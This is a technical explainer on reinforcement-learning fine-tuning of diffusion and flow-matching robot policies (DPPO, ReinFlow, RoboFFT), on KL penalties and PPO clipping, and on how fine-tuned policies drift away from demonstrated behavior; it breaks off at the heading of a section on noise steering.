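# Reward fine-tuning of diffusion robot policies and drift away from demonstrated behavior

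## Diffusion robot policies, demonstrations and drift

A diffusion policy is a robot controller that generates movements by starting from random noise and refining it in steps, much as image generators do with pictures. It takes in current readings from the robot's cameras and joint sensors and outputs a short sequence of movements. Engineers first train it by behavior cloning, in which they record people operating the robot and fit the policy to reproduce the recorded actions. The resulting pretrained policy often works only some of the time. Many groups then fine-tune it with reinforcement learning, in which the robot attempts the task repeatedly and training adjusts the policy to increase a numerical reward for good attempts.

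Fine-tuning on reward can raise a policy's success rate well above what imitating demonstrations achieves, but a reward for finishing the task doesn't keep the robot's movements similar to the demonstrated ones. Drift is any change in the distribution of actions, visited states or outcomes away from the pretrained policy or the demonstrations. Some drift is necessary for the policy to improve, so the difficulty is getting the useful changes without the others.

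### From noise to movement

*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gave the design its name. At each decision, the policy takes the last few frames of observation and draws a block of Gaussian noise, with one random number for each coordinate of each future action. A neural network takes the block and the observation and estimates which part of the block is noise. The policy subtracts a portion of that estimate, usually adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, and repeats this K times. The result is an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the policy outputs at once.

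The robot executes only the first part of the chunk before the policy takes in new images and plans again. If it replanned after every action, successive draws could follow different plans and the arm would jitter between them. If it executed too much of the chunk, it would react late when somebody bumped the object. Chi and colleagues found that executing eight steps worked best on most of their tasks. On their physical Push-T setup, where an arm pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, the policy produced ten commands per second, so the arm moved for 0.8 seconds before the policy used new images.

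Write $a^k$ for the chunk with $k$ denoising steps still to go and $s$ for the observation. One denoising step is then a draw from a Gaussian with a learned mean:

$$a^{k-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_k(a^k, \varepsilon_\theta(a^k, k, s)),\ \sigma_k^2 I\big)$$

Here $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $\mu_k$ is a fixed formula that converts the noise estimate into the center of the next sample, and $\sigma_k$ is the amount of fresh noise, which follows a preset schedule. Training takes a recorded chunk, chooses a step $k$ at random, adds a known amount of noise, and penalizes the squared difference between the true noise and the network's estimate. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) worked out this loss and its sampler for images in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Their sampler, DDPM, keeps $\sigma_k$ above zero, so two runs from the same starting noise can produce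 different results.

The other common sampler, DDIM, is deterministic. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020) introduced it in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, showing that the same trained network also works with $\sigma_k = 0$ if the formula for the next sample changes to match. At each step, DDIM estimates the clean sample and then moves part of the way back toward the noise. It can skip most of the steps, and on images it ran 10 to 50 times faster than DDPM at comparable quality. That speed matters on a robot. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 denoising steps but ran only 10 on hardware, producing a chunk in 0.1 seconds. With DDIM, the observation and the starting noise fully determine the chunk. Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the actions therefore match the demonstrations only if the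 starting noise comes from a standard Gaussian. Noise steering improves a frozen policy by choosing that noise some other way.

Flow matching is closely related to diffusion but does not use a noise schedule. Training joins a random noise sample $x_0$ to a recorded chunk $x_1$ by the straight line $x_\tau = (1-\tau)x_0 + \tau x_1$, with $\tau$ running from 0 to 1. The network learns a velocity field by predicting the direction $x_1 - x_0$ at each point on such lines, again with a squared-error loss. To act, the policy starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted velocity until $\tau = 1$. The path follows an ordinary differential equation, so it is deterministic once the noise is fixed. *Value Flows* (2025) credits that property with simpler training objectives and faster inference than diffusion. *π0* (2024), a well-known robot model built on a vision-language model, generates its action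 chunks with flow matching.

Diffusion is useful for generating motor commands because people solve the same task in different ways. In Push-T, the arm can pass the block on the left or the right, and a network that predicts the average demonstrated action would drive the arm into the middle. Chi and colleagues found that their diffusion policy approached from either side about equally often and stayed on one side within each attempt.

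This expressiveness makes the probability of a finished chunk hard to compute, which shapes all the fine-tuning methods. Each denoising step is a Gaussian whose density is easy to evaluate, but many noisy paths lead to the same chunk, and one would have to add up the probabilities of all of them. A diffusion policy therefore has no explicit likelihood for its final action, as *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (Ren, Lidard and colleagues, 2024) notes. Standard policy-gradient methods need that likelihood, and so does any direct measurement of how far the action distribution has moved. *RoboFFT* (2026) also starts from the problem this creates for policy-gradient methods.

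### What copying leaves out

Ren and colleagues give two reasons why a cloned policy may perform poorly: the demonstrations may be mediocre, and they may cover too few of the situations the robot will meet. Hardware trials by Chi and colleagues, who used no reward, illustrate both problems. Their two-armed robot learned to use a hand-cranked egg beater from 210 demonstrations and succeeded in 55% of 20 trials. One of the main causes of failure was that the egg beater started outside the range of positions in the data. In a mat-unrolling task, the policy succeeded in 75% of 20 trials, but when it missed the first grasp, it tended to get stuck repeating the same motion. The demonstrators probably seldom missed, which would leave the policy with few examples of recovery to copy.

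A third problem is that errors can compound even when the demonstrations are excellent. A small error puts the robot in a slightly unfamiliar position, where its next action is a little worse, which takes it further from the demonstrations. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that this growth can be exponential in the length of the task. It constructs control problems that look harmless, with smooth dynamics in which disturbances die out by themselves and a smooth, deterministic expert. For any learner that returns a similarly smooth, deterministic policy, the error over the executed trajectory is still at least of the order $C^T$ times the error on demonstrated states, where $T$ is the number of steps and $C$ is some number above 1. If $C$ were 1.1, fifty steps would multiply the error by about 117.

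These are worst-case results, and they apply only partly to diffusion policies. The proof covers policies whose randomness does not depend on the state, but a diffusion policy's does. In a simulation of the hard construction, Simchowitz and colleagues saw a diffusion policy accumulate less error than plain regression, and action chunks reduced the error further. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain why chunks help in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. Within a chunk, the robot does not react to its own small errors, so a faulty reaction cannot amplify them. The argument requires the robot to be stable when it carries out its commands without correction from the policy, which a low-level position controller typically ensures. Simchowitz and colleagues show that when the dynamics are unstable, no method that learns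 from expert recordings alone can avoid exponential error.

Accumulating error also motivates *REFINE-DP* (2026), which fine-tunes a diffusion policy that plans movements for a humanoid robot. The pretrained planner did not account for the robot's errors in carrying out its plans, and these errors built up over long tasks, causing some of the tasks to fail.

### What reward adds

Reinforcement learning supplies the information that recordings lack, namely what happens after the robot's own actions. At each step the environment returns a reward, often 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. The return is the sum of future rewards, usually with later ones discounted. A policy-gradient update runs the current policy, compares the returns, and changes the weights so that actions followed by high returns become more probable:

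$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, r_t\Big]$$

where $r_t$ is the return from step $t$ onward. In practice, subtracting an estimate of the return one would expect in that state makes the updates less noisy. Other methods learn a critic, a function that estimates the future reward of an action in a state, and push the policy toward actions with high estimates.

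During reward fine-tuning, the robot collects experience in the states its own actions lead to, including missed grasps. In simulation, engineers can also randomly vary properties such as friction and mass during training, and *REFINE-DP* lists the resulting robustness as a second benefit, alongside a higher success rate. Starting from a cloned policy makes this training practical, because a robot that begins with random movements would almost never complete a long manipulation task and earn a reward. *RoboFFT* describes training from scratch as often impractical for this reason.

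A reward includes only what its designer put into it. If a robot earns 1 for finishing a task regardless of how it does so, a gentle success scores the same as a violent one. With discounting, the violent success may score higher if it is faster.

### The price of moving away

The usual way to keep a fine-tuned policy near its origin is to charge for the distance. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy $\pi$ and the pretrained policy $\pi_0$:

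$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}\right]$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two policies agree and infinite if the new policy does something the pretrained policy ruled out. Because the average is taken over what the new policy does, dropping a rare behavior increases the divergence much less than switching to it entirely. If the pretrained policy did something 10% of the time, dropping it gives a divergence of 0.11 nats, and doing nothing else gives 2.30 nats.

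KL-regularized reinforcement learning maximizes the expected reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence. The coefficient $\beta$ is the temperature. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyze the objective for language models, but the mathematics does not depend on what the actions are. Its optimum is

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(a \mid s)\, \exp\big(r(s,a)/\beta\big)$$

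with $Z$ the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. So the best policy is the pretrained one, reweighted exponentially by reward. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out the proof line by line, and it is short. Insert the definition of $\pi^*$ into the objective and it becomes $\beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only at $\pi = \pi^*$.

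A case with two actions shows the sizes involved, using the version for discrete choices in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), where $Z$ is a plain sum. Suppose the pretrained policy takes action A with probability 0.10 and action B with probability 0.90, that A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0, and that the temperature is 0.5. The weight of A becomes $0.10 \times e^{2} \approx 0.739$ and the weight of B stays at 0.90, so $Z \approx 1.639$ and the new probability of A is $0.739/1.639 \approx 0.45$. The divergence is $0.45 \ln(0.45/0.10) + 0.55 \ln(0.55/0.90) \approx 0.41$ nats. Expected reward has gone from 0.10 to 0.45, and after paying $0.5 \times 0.41$ for the move the objective stands at about 0.25. Always choosing A would earn the full reward of 1 but cost 2.30 nats, for a total of −0.15, which is worse than not fine-tuning at all. The answer depends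 heavily on the temperature:

| Temperature | New probability of A | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | above 0.999 | 2.30 |

The formula also caps how far a rare action can rise. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a temperature of 0.5, no action's probability can grow by more than a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, so a one-in-a-million movement stays below one in a hundred thousand. The cap loosens quickly as the temperature falls, and at 0.1 the factor is about 22,000. In robot learning, a critic's estimate usually replaces the reward. These estimates can span a much wider range than 0 to 1, and the exponential magnifies any errors in them.

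Nobody can directly compute the divergence between two diffusion policies' final action chunks. In *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tune flow policies and instead use the path KL, which is the divergence between whole denoising trajectories. They prove that the path KL is at least as large as the divergence between the final actions, so a KL budget, or chosen upper limit, that holds for the paths also holds for the actions.

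### Four kinds of drift

The drift described so far is in single actions. In a given state, the fine-tuned policy assigns different probabilities to actions than the pretrained policy does. A KL penalty measures this difference, which is only part of what fine-tuning changes.

Drift in actions leads to drift in visited states, because each action affects where the robot goes next and small differences add up. If the fine-tuned policy diverges from the pretrained one by 0.41 nats at each of 20 decisions, their distributions over whole episodes diverge by 8.2 nats. The results on compounding error concern imitation rather than reward fine-tuning, but the same mechanism applies because an action's physical effect does not depend on why the action changed. State drift also undermines the penalty for diverging from the pretrained policy. In a state far from every demonstration, the pretrained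 policy is extrapolating, so staying close to it guarantees little.

A policy can also lose variety. Korbak and colleagues show that pure reward maximization puts all probability on the highest-scoring outputs, even when the reward is perfect. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026) reports that standard fine-tuning of robot policies progressively removed distinct ways of doing a task as their rewards became unequal, while an added regularization term largely preserved them. The reweighting formula shows why unequal rewards matter. If passing the Push-T block on the left earns 1 and passing it on the right earns 0.9, a policy that starts with an even split shifts to 55 to 45 in favor of the left at a temperature of 0.5, and to 88 to 12 at a temperature of 0.05. This mode collapse can occur without any unfamiliar movements, but it leaves the robot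 with fewer alternatives when something blocks its usual route.

Finally, outcomes can change much more or much less than the robot's motion does. They include the success rate, which fine-tuning is supposed to change, as well as the time taken, the force on the object and any damage or spills. A shift of a few millimeters may decide whether a peg enters its hole, while a large detour through free space may have no effect that matters. If a learned reward model scores the attempts, its errors can even make outcomes worse while the measured reward rises.

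Very different changes in a policy's behavior can produce the same KL divergence. If a policy that used to go left or right with equal probability now always goes left, it has moved 0.69 nats, though people demonstrated every action it takes. Raising the probability of an action from one in a thousand to about one in six also moves the policy about 0.69 nats. The second change is the greater concern for people near the robot.

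An out-of-distribution action is one that the demonstrations make very unlikely in the given state, but it may be harmless or useful. In a Push-T trial, Chi and colleagues moved the block out of place after the robot had finished pushing and was heading to its resting zone. The policy turned the arm around and pushed the block back, which no demonstration had shown.

The opposite case comes from a human operator in the same laboratory's egg beater task. Before the team added force feedback to the controls, an expert operator failed all ten attempts. The robot pulled the crank handle off in five of them and hit its torque limit in two. With force feedback, the same operator succeeded in all ten attempts. If the first ten recordings had gone into the training set, wrenching at the crank would have been an in-distribution action, and a KL penalty would have kept the fine-tuned policy close to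 it.

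## Policy gradients through the denoising steps

A policy-gradient update needs the probability of the action chunk that the robot executed, which for a diffusion policy is an integral over every denoising path that could have produced it:

$$\pi_\theta(a^0 \mid s) = \int p(a^K) \prod_{k=1}^{K} \pi_\theta(a^{k-1} \mid a^k, s)\; da^1 \cdots da^K$$

For a chunk of four seven-number actions and 20 denoising steps, that means integrating over 560 variables. One can estimate the result indirectly by converting the sampler into a deterministic differential equation and tracking how the density changes along the solution. When Ren and colleagues tried this, it improved a simulated hopping robot's performance, but no more than their own method did, and it took more time and memory. On Can, a simulated pick-and-place task, the success rate fell to zero.

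Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization (DPPO) avoids integrating over all the denoising paths that could produce an action. It treats each denoising step as a decision whose probability has a simple formula. *MoDex* (2026), which applies DPPO to a robot hand that grasps several objects in sequence, calls DPPO the primary reinforcement-learning method for fine-tuning diffusion policies.

### Two layers of decisions

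The outer layer is the task, in which the robot observes $s_t$, executes an action chunk and receives a reward. DPPO inserts an inner layer between observation and execution. There, the "state" is the observation together with the partly denoised chunk $a^k$, and the "action" is the slightly cleaner chunk $a^{k-1}$. The reward is zero at every inner step except the last, when the robot executes $a^0$. DPPO treats the starting noise $a^K$ as part of the environment, so training does not control it.

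Each inner decision is a draw from a Gaussian, and its log-probability is a scaled squared distance:

$$\log \pi_\theta(a^{k-1} \mid a^k, s) = -\frac{\lVert a^{k-1} - \mu_k \rVert^2}{2\sigma_k^2} + \text{const}$$

The update raises the probability of the individual denoising steps that led to good outcomes. Because the expected reward is an average over denoising paths, making the successful paths more likely increases it.

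When each denoising step counts as a decision, an episode of 100 chunks with 20 denoising steps each becomes a chain of 2,000 decisions instead of 100. Ren and colleagues found that policy gradients were still useful for fine-tuning, with the help of several design choices, although earlier researchers had predicted that the extra randomness would make them too noisy.

One choice concerns how to credit a denoising step for an outcome that comes much later. DPPO gives each step the advantage

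$$\hat{A} = \gamma_{\text{denoise}}^{\,k}\,\big(r_t - V(s_t)\big)$$

where $r_t$ is the return that followed the chunk, $V(s_t)$ is a learned estimate of the return expected from that state, and $k$ is the number of denoising steps still to go after this one. All the steps behind a chunk therefore share the same credit, except that the denoising discount $\gamma_{\text{denoise}}$ gives less weight to the noisier ones. With ten trained steps and a discount of 0.9, the noisiest step has a weight of 0.39. With a discount of 0.5, it has a weight of only 0.002 and hardly learns from the reward. In the ablations, 0.8 beat 0.5 on two locomotion tasks, the value made no visible difference on Can, and 0.5 was slightly better on Square, in which the arm places a square nut on a rod.

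The value estimate depends only on the environment state and ignores the half-denoised action. Ren and colleagues compared it with two alternatives that also took an action as input. Both did better on the simple hopping task, but the state-only estimate was consistently better on the harder tasks. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning the value of a single high-dimensional, highly random action chunk. Methods that rely on a critic have to estimate that value, and several of those in the comparison lost performance at the start of fine-tuning.

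DPPO can also freeze the pretrained network for the early denoising steps and train a copy of it for only the last few. Training ten steps gave the best overall efficiency, while training only three slowed learning and lowered the final result, especially on the Can task. The frozen steps still produce a rough version of the pretrained policy's action chunk, but the method doesn't limit how far the later, trained steps can move it, so freezing doesn't ensure that the policy stays close to its pretrained behavior.

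### Two noise floors

The denoising noise also provides exploration by making the robot try different actions in the same situation. The usual schedule shrinks this noise to around 0.0001 by the final step, which leaves almost no exploration. DPPO therefore sets a minimum noise level, typically between 0.01 and 0.1 in normalized action units. On Square, the policy collapsed unless the minimum was at least 0.1. Ren and colleagues suspect that with less noise, the policy over-optimized on a narrow set of samples. The furniture assembly tasks needed a smaller minimum, 0.04, because more noise would have stopped the pretrained policy from ever succeeding and receiving a reward.

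DPPO applies a separate floor of 0.1 to the noise standard deviation when it calculates probabilities. If an update shifts the mean of a 28-number action chunk by 0.01 in every coordinate, the KL divergence between the old and new Gaussians is 0.14 nats at a standard deviation of 0.1. At 0.001, the same shift gives 1,400 nats, and the probability ratios in the update would become extreme.

The noise floor keeps training stable, but it also affects the measured change in the policy. In furniture assembly, the algorithm samples the final denoising steps with a noise level of 0.04 but computes their probabilities as if it were 0.1. KL divergence between Gaussians scales with $1/\sigma^2$, so the calculation understates the change in the sampled distribution by a factor of 6.25. Ren and colleagues remove nearly all the extra noise for testing, so the policy they evaluate differs from both the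 sampled distribution and the one used to compute probabilities.

### What clipping limits

DPPO makes its updates with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that reuses each batch of experience for several gradient steps. PPO compares the new policy with the one that collected the batch through the ratio $\rho = \pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{old}}$, here computed for a single denoising step, and maximizes

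$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)\Big]$$

If a denoising step led to a good outcome, increasing its probability improves the objective until $\rho$ reaches $1+\epsilon$. Beyond that point the objective is flat, so the sample stops contributing to the gradient. The same happens for bad outcomes when decreasing the step's probability brings $\rho$ down to $1-\epsilon$. Ren and colleagues choose $\epsilon$ so that clipping affects 10% to 20% of the samples (0.01 on Robomimic). They use a tenth of that value at the noisiest trained step.

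The formula limits how far the policy moves from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy from the previous iteration. The pretrained policy fills that role only at the start, so the formula doesn't limit how far the policy drifts from it over many iterations. DPPO also ends an iteration's updates early if the KL divergence from the previous policy reaches 1. This check doesn't limit total drift either, and the divergence never reached 1 in practice.

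Small permitted changes can add up quickly. Suppose each update shifts a Gaussian policy's mean by the same small amount in the same direction, with a KL divergence of 0.001 nats between successive policies. After 100 updates, the policy is 10 nats from where it began, because KL divergence grows with the square of the distance. If the updates had gone in random directions, the total would be about 0.1 nats. A reward that keeps favoring the same change, such as a faster approach, produces drift closer to the first case.

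Clipping doesn't strictly limit single updates either. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) measured ratios above 4 on almost all its benchmark tasks, although the upper clipping limit was 1.2. A clipped sample contributes no gradient, but all samples share the same network weights, so the gradient from other samples can move its ratio further past the limit. The conditions for this held in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) also points out that a sample with zero gradient does nothing to bring the policy back. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) shows that keeping ratios between 0.5 and 2 would limit total variation, another measure of distance, but that the clipped objective does not by itself keep them in that range.

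Wang and colleagues also prove that the KL divergence can be unbounded even when the ratio at the sampled action stays within its limits. Their construction narrows a Gaussian while moving its mean, so that the density at the sampled point is unchanged. DPPO's fixed noise levels rule this out, but the mean can still jump to the opposite side of the sample, at the same distance from it. The ratio is then exactly 1, while the divergence for a typical 28-number sample is 56 nats. A batch with many samples makes such a jump unlikely. Wang and colleagues' experiments did not use diffusion policies, and DPPO's clipping range is much tighter than the 0.2 they tested, so their numbers don't carry over directly. Their explanation of how samples escape the range still applies, because DPPO's samples also share weights.

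### Results in simulation

Robomimic is a set of simulated manipulation tasks with recorded human demonstrations. Ren and colleagues pretrained on 300 demonstrations per task for policies given exact object positions and 100 for those given camera images, then fine-tuned with a reward of 1 for completing the task. With exact positions, DPPO reached about 100% success on Lift and Can, and over 90% on Transport, where two arms uncover a bin and pass a hammer between them. They compared it with a conventional policy that outputs a single Gaussian and trains with the same PPO objective. With camera images, the Gaussian policy stayed at its initial success rate of 0% on Transport, while DPPO passed 50%, which they believe no earlier reinforcement-learning method had done.

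In the longer Furniture-Bench tasks, the robot assembles a lamp, a round table or one leg of a square table. It starts from 50 demonstrations and earns a reward for each completed stage. DPPO improved the policy on all three tasks at both levels of starting randomness. The Gaussian policy's success rate fell to zero on the round table at both levels and on the table leg at the higher level. On the lamp at the higher level, it fell to zero in all but one run. With only ten demonstrations, DPPO reached a 60% success rate on the table leg. The table-leg policy also ran on a physical arm.

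These figures are success rates, each averaged over three training runs. They show that gradients through the denoising chain work, but a policy could reach 90% whether its movements are close to the demonstrations or far from them.

DPPO was weaker when the demonstrations were incomplete. In the simulated Franka Kitchen, some datasets contain recordings that complete only part of a four-part task. Individual DPPO runs settled on policies that completed two or three of the parts, which Ren and colleagues attribute to pretraining that failed to capture all the behaviors in the data. A rival method that kept the demonstrations in its training data depended less on the quality of pretraining. DPPO uses no demonstrations during fine-tuning, so the policy can learn what pretraining missed only from the reward.

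### Does exploration stay near the demonstrations?

DPPO has no penalty for leaving the pretrained policy. Ren and colleagues justify this by saying that its exploration stays on the data manifold, the region of possible movements that the demonstrations occupy. They argue that a Gaussian policy adds noise once, to the finished action, and nothing corrects the result, whereas in a diffusion policy each denoising step adds noise and the next step also pushes the action chunk back toward what the network learned from the demonstrations. The noise passes through a network that generates the whole chunk together, so the deviations form coherent movements instead of jitter.

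Most of the evidence comes from Avoid, a simulated task in which an arm must cross a table without hitting obstacles. The policy outputs a two-dimensional target position, so its paths are easy to plot. Ren and colleagues made three small datasets, each with two distinct routes, pretrained several kinds of policy on them, and rewarded only crossings along the topmost route. In the first iteration of fine-tuning, DPPO's paths spread widely around the two demonstrated routes. The Gaussian policy's paths were less structured, and those of a policy that mixes several Gaussians covered a smaller area.

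A further test isolated the mechanism by using a deterministic sampler and adding noise only to the finished chunk, as a Gaussian policy does. The paths became less orderly, especially in one of the three datasets, and learning on Can and Square was slower. This is better evidence than the comparison between policy types because both conditions use the same network.

The team also disturbed training by adding a random offset to every action from the fifth iteration on. The offset grew over five iterations until it lay between 0.1 and 0.2 on an action scale from 0 to 1. Because both limits are positive, it persistently pushed actions in one direction as well as adding noise. The Gaussian and mixture policies collapsed, while DPPO kept its performance as long as it used at least four denoising steps. This robustness is useful, but the test measured success under disturbance, not similarity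 to the demonstrations. A policy that learns to cancel a constant push has to output different actions from the pretrained one.

Ren and colleagues report one exception, the lamp task with low randomness, where DPPO did slightly worse than the Gaussian policy. They suspect that staying near the demonstrations is a handicap when a task requires aggressive, unstructured exploration. They expect the benefit to be greatest when pretraining covers the relevant ways to succeed. When they trained locomotion policies from scratch, with no demonstrations to stay near, DPPO explored no better than the Gaussian policy.

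The exploration plots are limited as evidence about drift because they come from the first iteration. The weights are still those of the pretrained policy, so the plots show how that policy behaves with extra noise and give little information about where it ends up after a hundred updates. Other plots in the same work follow the actions at the fork between the two routes during training. The distribution of these actions gradually narrows, as expected when only one route earns a reward. The Avoid plots don't include a numerical measure of drift, but one could have been computed. For the trained denoising steps, the path KL from the pretrained policy is the average of $\sum_k \lVert \mu_k^{\text{new}} - \mu_k^{\text{pre}} \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_k^2$ along the new policy's own paths, and DPPO already computes $\mu_k^{\text{new}}$.

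Starting from a well-behaved policy may not preserve variety either. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, which uses DPPO as a baseline, points out that existing fine-tuning methods, including DPPO, have no explicit mechanism for keeping several ways of doing a task and often converge on one.

Some of the variety may be gone before fine-tuning begins. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) trained policies to rotate a T-shaped object, using equal numbers of clockwise and counterclockwise demonstrations in every training batch. In all ten training runs, the policy turned the object almost always in one direction, and that direction varied from run to run. Chi and colleagues, by contrast, saw an even split in their Push-T policy. Still, a behavior's absence after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the reward removed it unless someone also checked the pretrained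 policy.

### Extending the method to flow policies

A flow-matching policy's steps are deterministic, so they have no probability density for DPPO to differentiate. The density of the finished action has an exact formula that involves integrating the divergence of the velocity field along the path. PolicyFlow, described in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), estimates that integral with random probes and uses the result in PPO. The estimate has sampling error, and it becomes less accurate when the policy takes only a few large steps, as robots often need for speed.

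Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ReinFlow*, put the noise back in instead. A small extra network chooses how much to add at each step:

$$a^{k+1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(a^k + v_\theta(t_k, a^k, s)\,\Delta t_k,\ \ \sigma_{\theta'}^2(t_k, a^k, s)\big)$$

Here $k$ counts upward from noise to action, $v_\theta$ is the pretrained velocity field, and $\sigma_{\theta'}$ comes from the new noise network. Every step is Gaussian again, so the probability of a whole path can be computed exactly, however few steps there are. PPO trains both networks together. The noise network is discarded after fine-tuning, which makes the policy deterministic again given its starting noise.

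On three Robomimic tasks with camera images, ReinFlow raised success rates by an average of 45.77%. It matched DPPO with fewer denoising steps, using one on Can and Square and four on Transport, while DPPO used five. Across all its simulated tasks, ReinFlow took 62.82% less time than DPPO. The amount of noise mattered more than any other setting. On a simulated four-legged robot, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 left the policy near its pretrained level, while noise above a certain threshold led to policies with three times the reward.

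ReinFlow can also penalize distance from the pretrained policy, but Zhang and colleagues found this generally unnecessary. On a simulated humanoid, weakening the penalty let the policy move away from its pretrained behavior and get more reward. But the humanoid's demonstrations came from another trained agent, and its reward scored movement continuously. In that setting, leaving the demonstrations behind is mostly a gain. When people provide the demonstrations and the reward measures only task completion, a policy that moves away from the demonstrated behavior could lose things the reward doesn't measure. By default, ReinFlow uses no regularization on the image-based manipulation tasks.

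### Training on the forward noising process

DPPO and ReinFlow both work backward through the sampling chain, which is slow. A newer family of methods skips the chain and reuses the pretraining loss. The idea is that a policy is likely to generate a chunk if its network can accurately recover that chunk after noise is added, so a drop in the loss on an executed chunk can stand in for a rise in its probability. *Flow Matching Policy Gradients* (2025) introduced this for flow policies as Flow Policy Optimization (FPO), and *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026) revised it for real robots.

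*RoboFFT* adapts the approach to manipulation, for both diffusion and flow policies. The robot executes a chunk $a$. The algorithm adds random noise to that chunk at random levels, measures the loss $\mathcal{L}$ of the old and new networks on the same noisy versions, and forms the ratio

$$\hat{\rho} = \exp\big(\alpha\,[\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(a, s) - \mathcal{L}_\theta(a, s)]\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is a scale that the user tunes. This replaces $\rho$ in the clipped PPO objective.

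The justification for this substitute relies on the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which never exceeds the true log-probability. With suitable weighting, the loss equals the negative ELBO plus a constant, as *ReFPO* (2026) also explains for FPO, and the constant cancels in the difference between losses. Before scaling by $\alpha$, the substitute therefore equals the true ratio multiplied by $\exp(\text{gap}_{\text{old}} - \text{gap}_{\text{new}})$, where each gap is the log-probability minus its ELBO. The substitute is accurate only if an update leaves the gap nearly unchanged.

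*RoboFFT* checks this on Square by comparing its ratio with a reference ratio computed in ReinFlow's way, using 2,048 chunks per iteration. The two ratios ranked the chunks quite differently, with a rank correlation of around 0.2. Their values were close, and near the end of training they differed by less than 5% on at least 90% of the chunks. This closeness is weak evidence of agreement, because the clipping range was 0.02 and most ratios therefore probably stayed near 1, where any two values differ by only a few percent. Clipping in RoboFFT therefore restrains a proxy that agrees only loosely with the probability of the action. As in DPPO, the clipping is also relative to the previous policy.

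The method still works well in simulation. On the four Robomimic tasks, it was competitive with or better than DPPO and ReinFlow, with the clearest advantage on Square and Transport with camera images. Its updates ran 38 times faster than DPPO's on the tasks with exact positions and 1.53 times faster than ReinFlow's, not counting the time to collect experience. It also improved the 3.3-billion-parameter π0 on two sets of simulated tasks. In a ten-run comparison on Square, plain FPO got worse during fine-tuning.

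The ablations suggest that limiting the size of each update matters even when the ratio is only a rough estimate. Without the clipped objective, early training on Square was less stable and performance on Transport collapsed. The diffusion version needed a further limit because bad outcomes produced disproportionately large updates. *RoboFFT* multiplies their contribution by 0.125 on several tasks, and without this scaling, fine-tuning on Square deteriorated sharply.

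*RoboFFT* also compares the action distributions of the pretrained and fine-tuned policies. At each state along one successful Square attempt, each policy generated 64 action chunks from the same starting noises. The fine-tuned policy's chunks varied less around grasping, transport and alignment, and a separately trained critic rated them higher. One attempt can't establish how general this pattern is, but it fits the exponential reweighting that KL-regularized training would produce.

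That connection is exact for a simpler related method, reward-weighted flow matching, which *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* attributes to Pfrommer and colleagues. This method multiplies the loss on each trajectory by $\exp(\alpha R)$, where $R$ is the trajectory's reward and $\alpha$ here sets the strength of the weighting. A policy that fits this loss perfectly reproduces the demonstration distribution reweighted by the same factor. This distribution has the same form as the KL-regularized optimum with a temperature of $1/\alpha$, so one round of training has a built-in limit on drift. If later rounds train on the policy's own output, the exponents add up, and after ten rounds the effective temperature is a tenth of its original value.

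On Square and Transport, the diffusion version of RoboFFT adds an anchor loss to stop the policy from drifting away from actions that work. A frozen copy of the policy generates action chunks, and the loss penalizes the trained policy for failing to reproduce them. The frozen copy is initially the pretrained policy, but it is replaced with the current policy whenever the current policy equals or beats the best success rate so far. After the first replacement, the loss keeps the policy near its best version so far, even if that version has moved far from the demonstrations.

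## Steering or correcting a frozen policy

DPPO, ReinFlow and RoboFFT all change the weights of the pretrained policy. Other methods freeze those weights and train a small network alongside them. In noise steering, the small network chooses the noise from which the frozen policy generates its action chunk. In residual correction, the small network adds an adjustment to the finished chunk. Freezing the weights preserves what the policy learned from people, but the robot's behavior can still drift. Unusual noise can lead the frozen policy to generate unusual actions, and a residual correction changes the actions after the policy has generated them.

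### Choosing the noise

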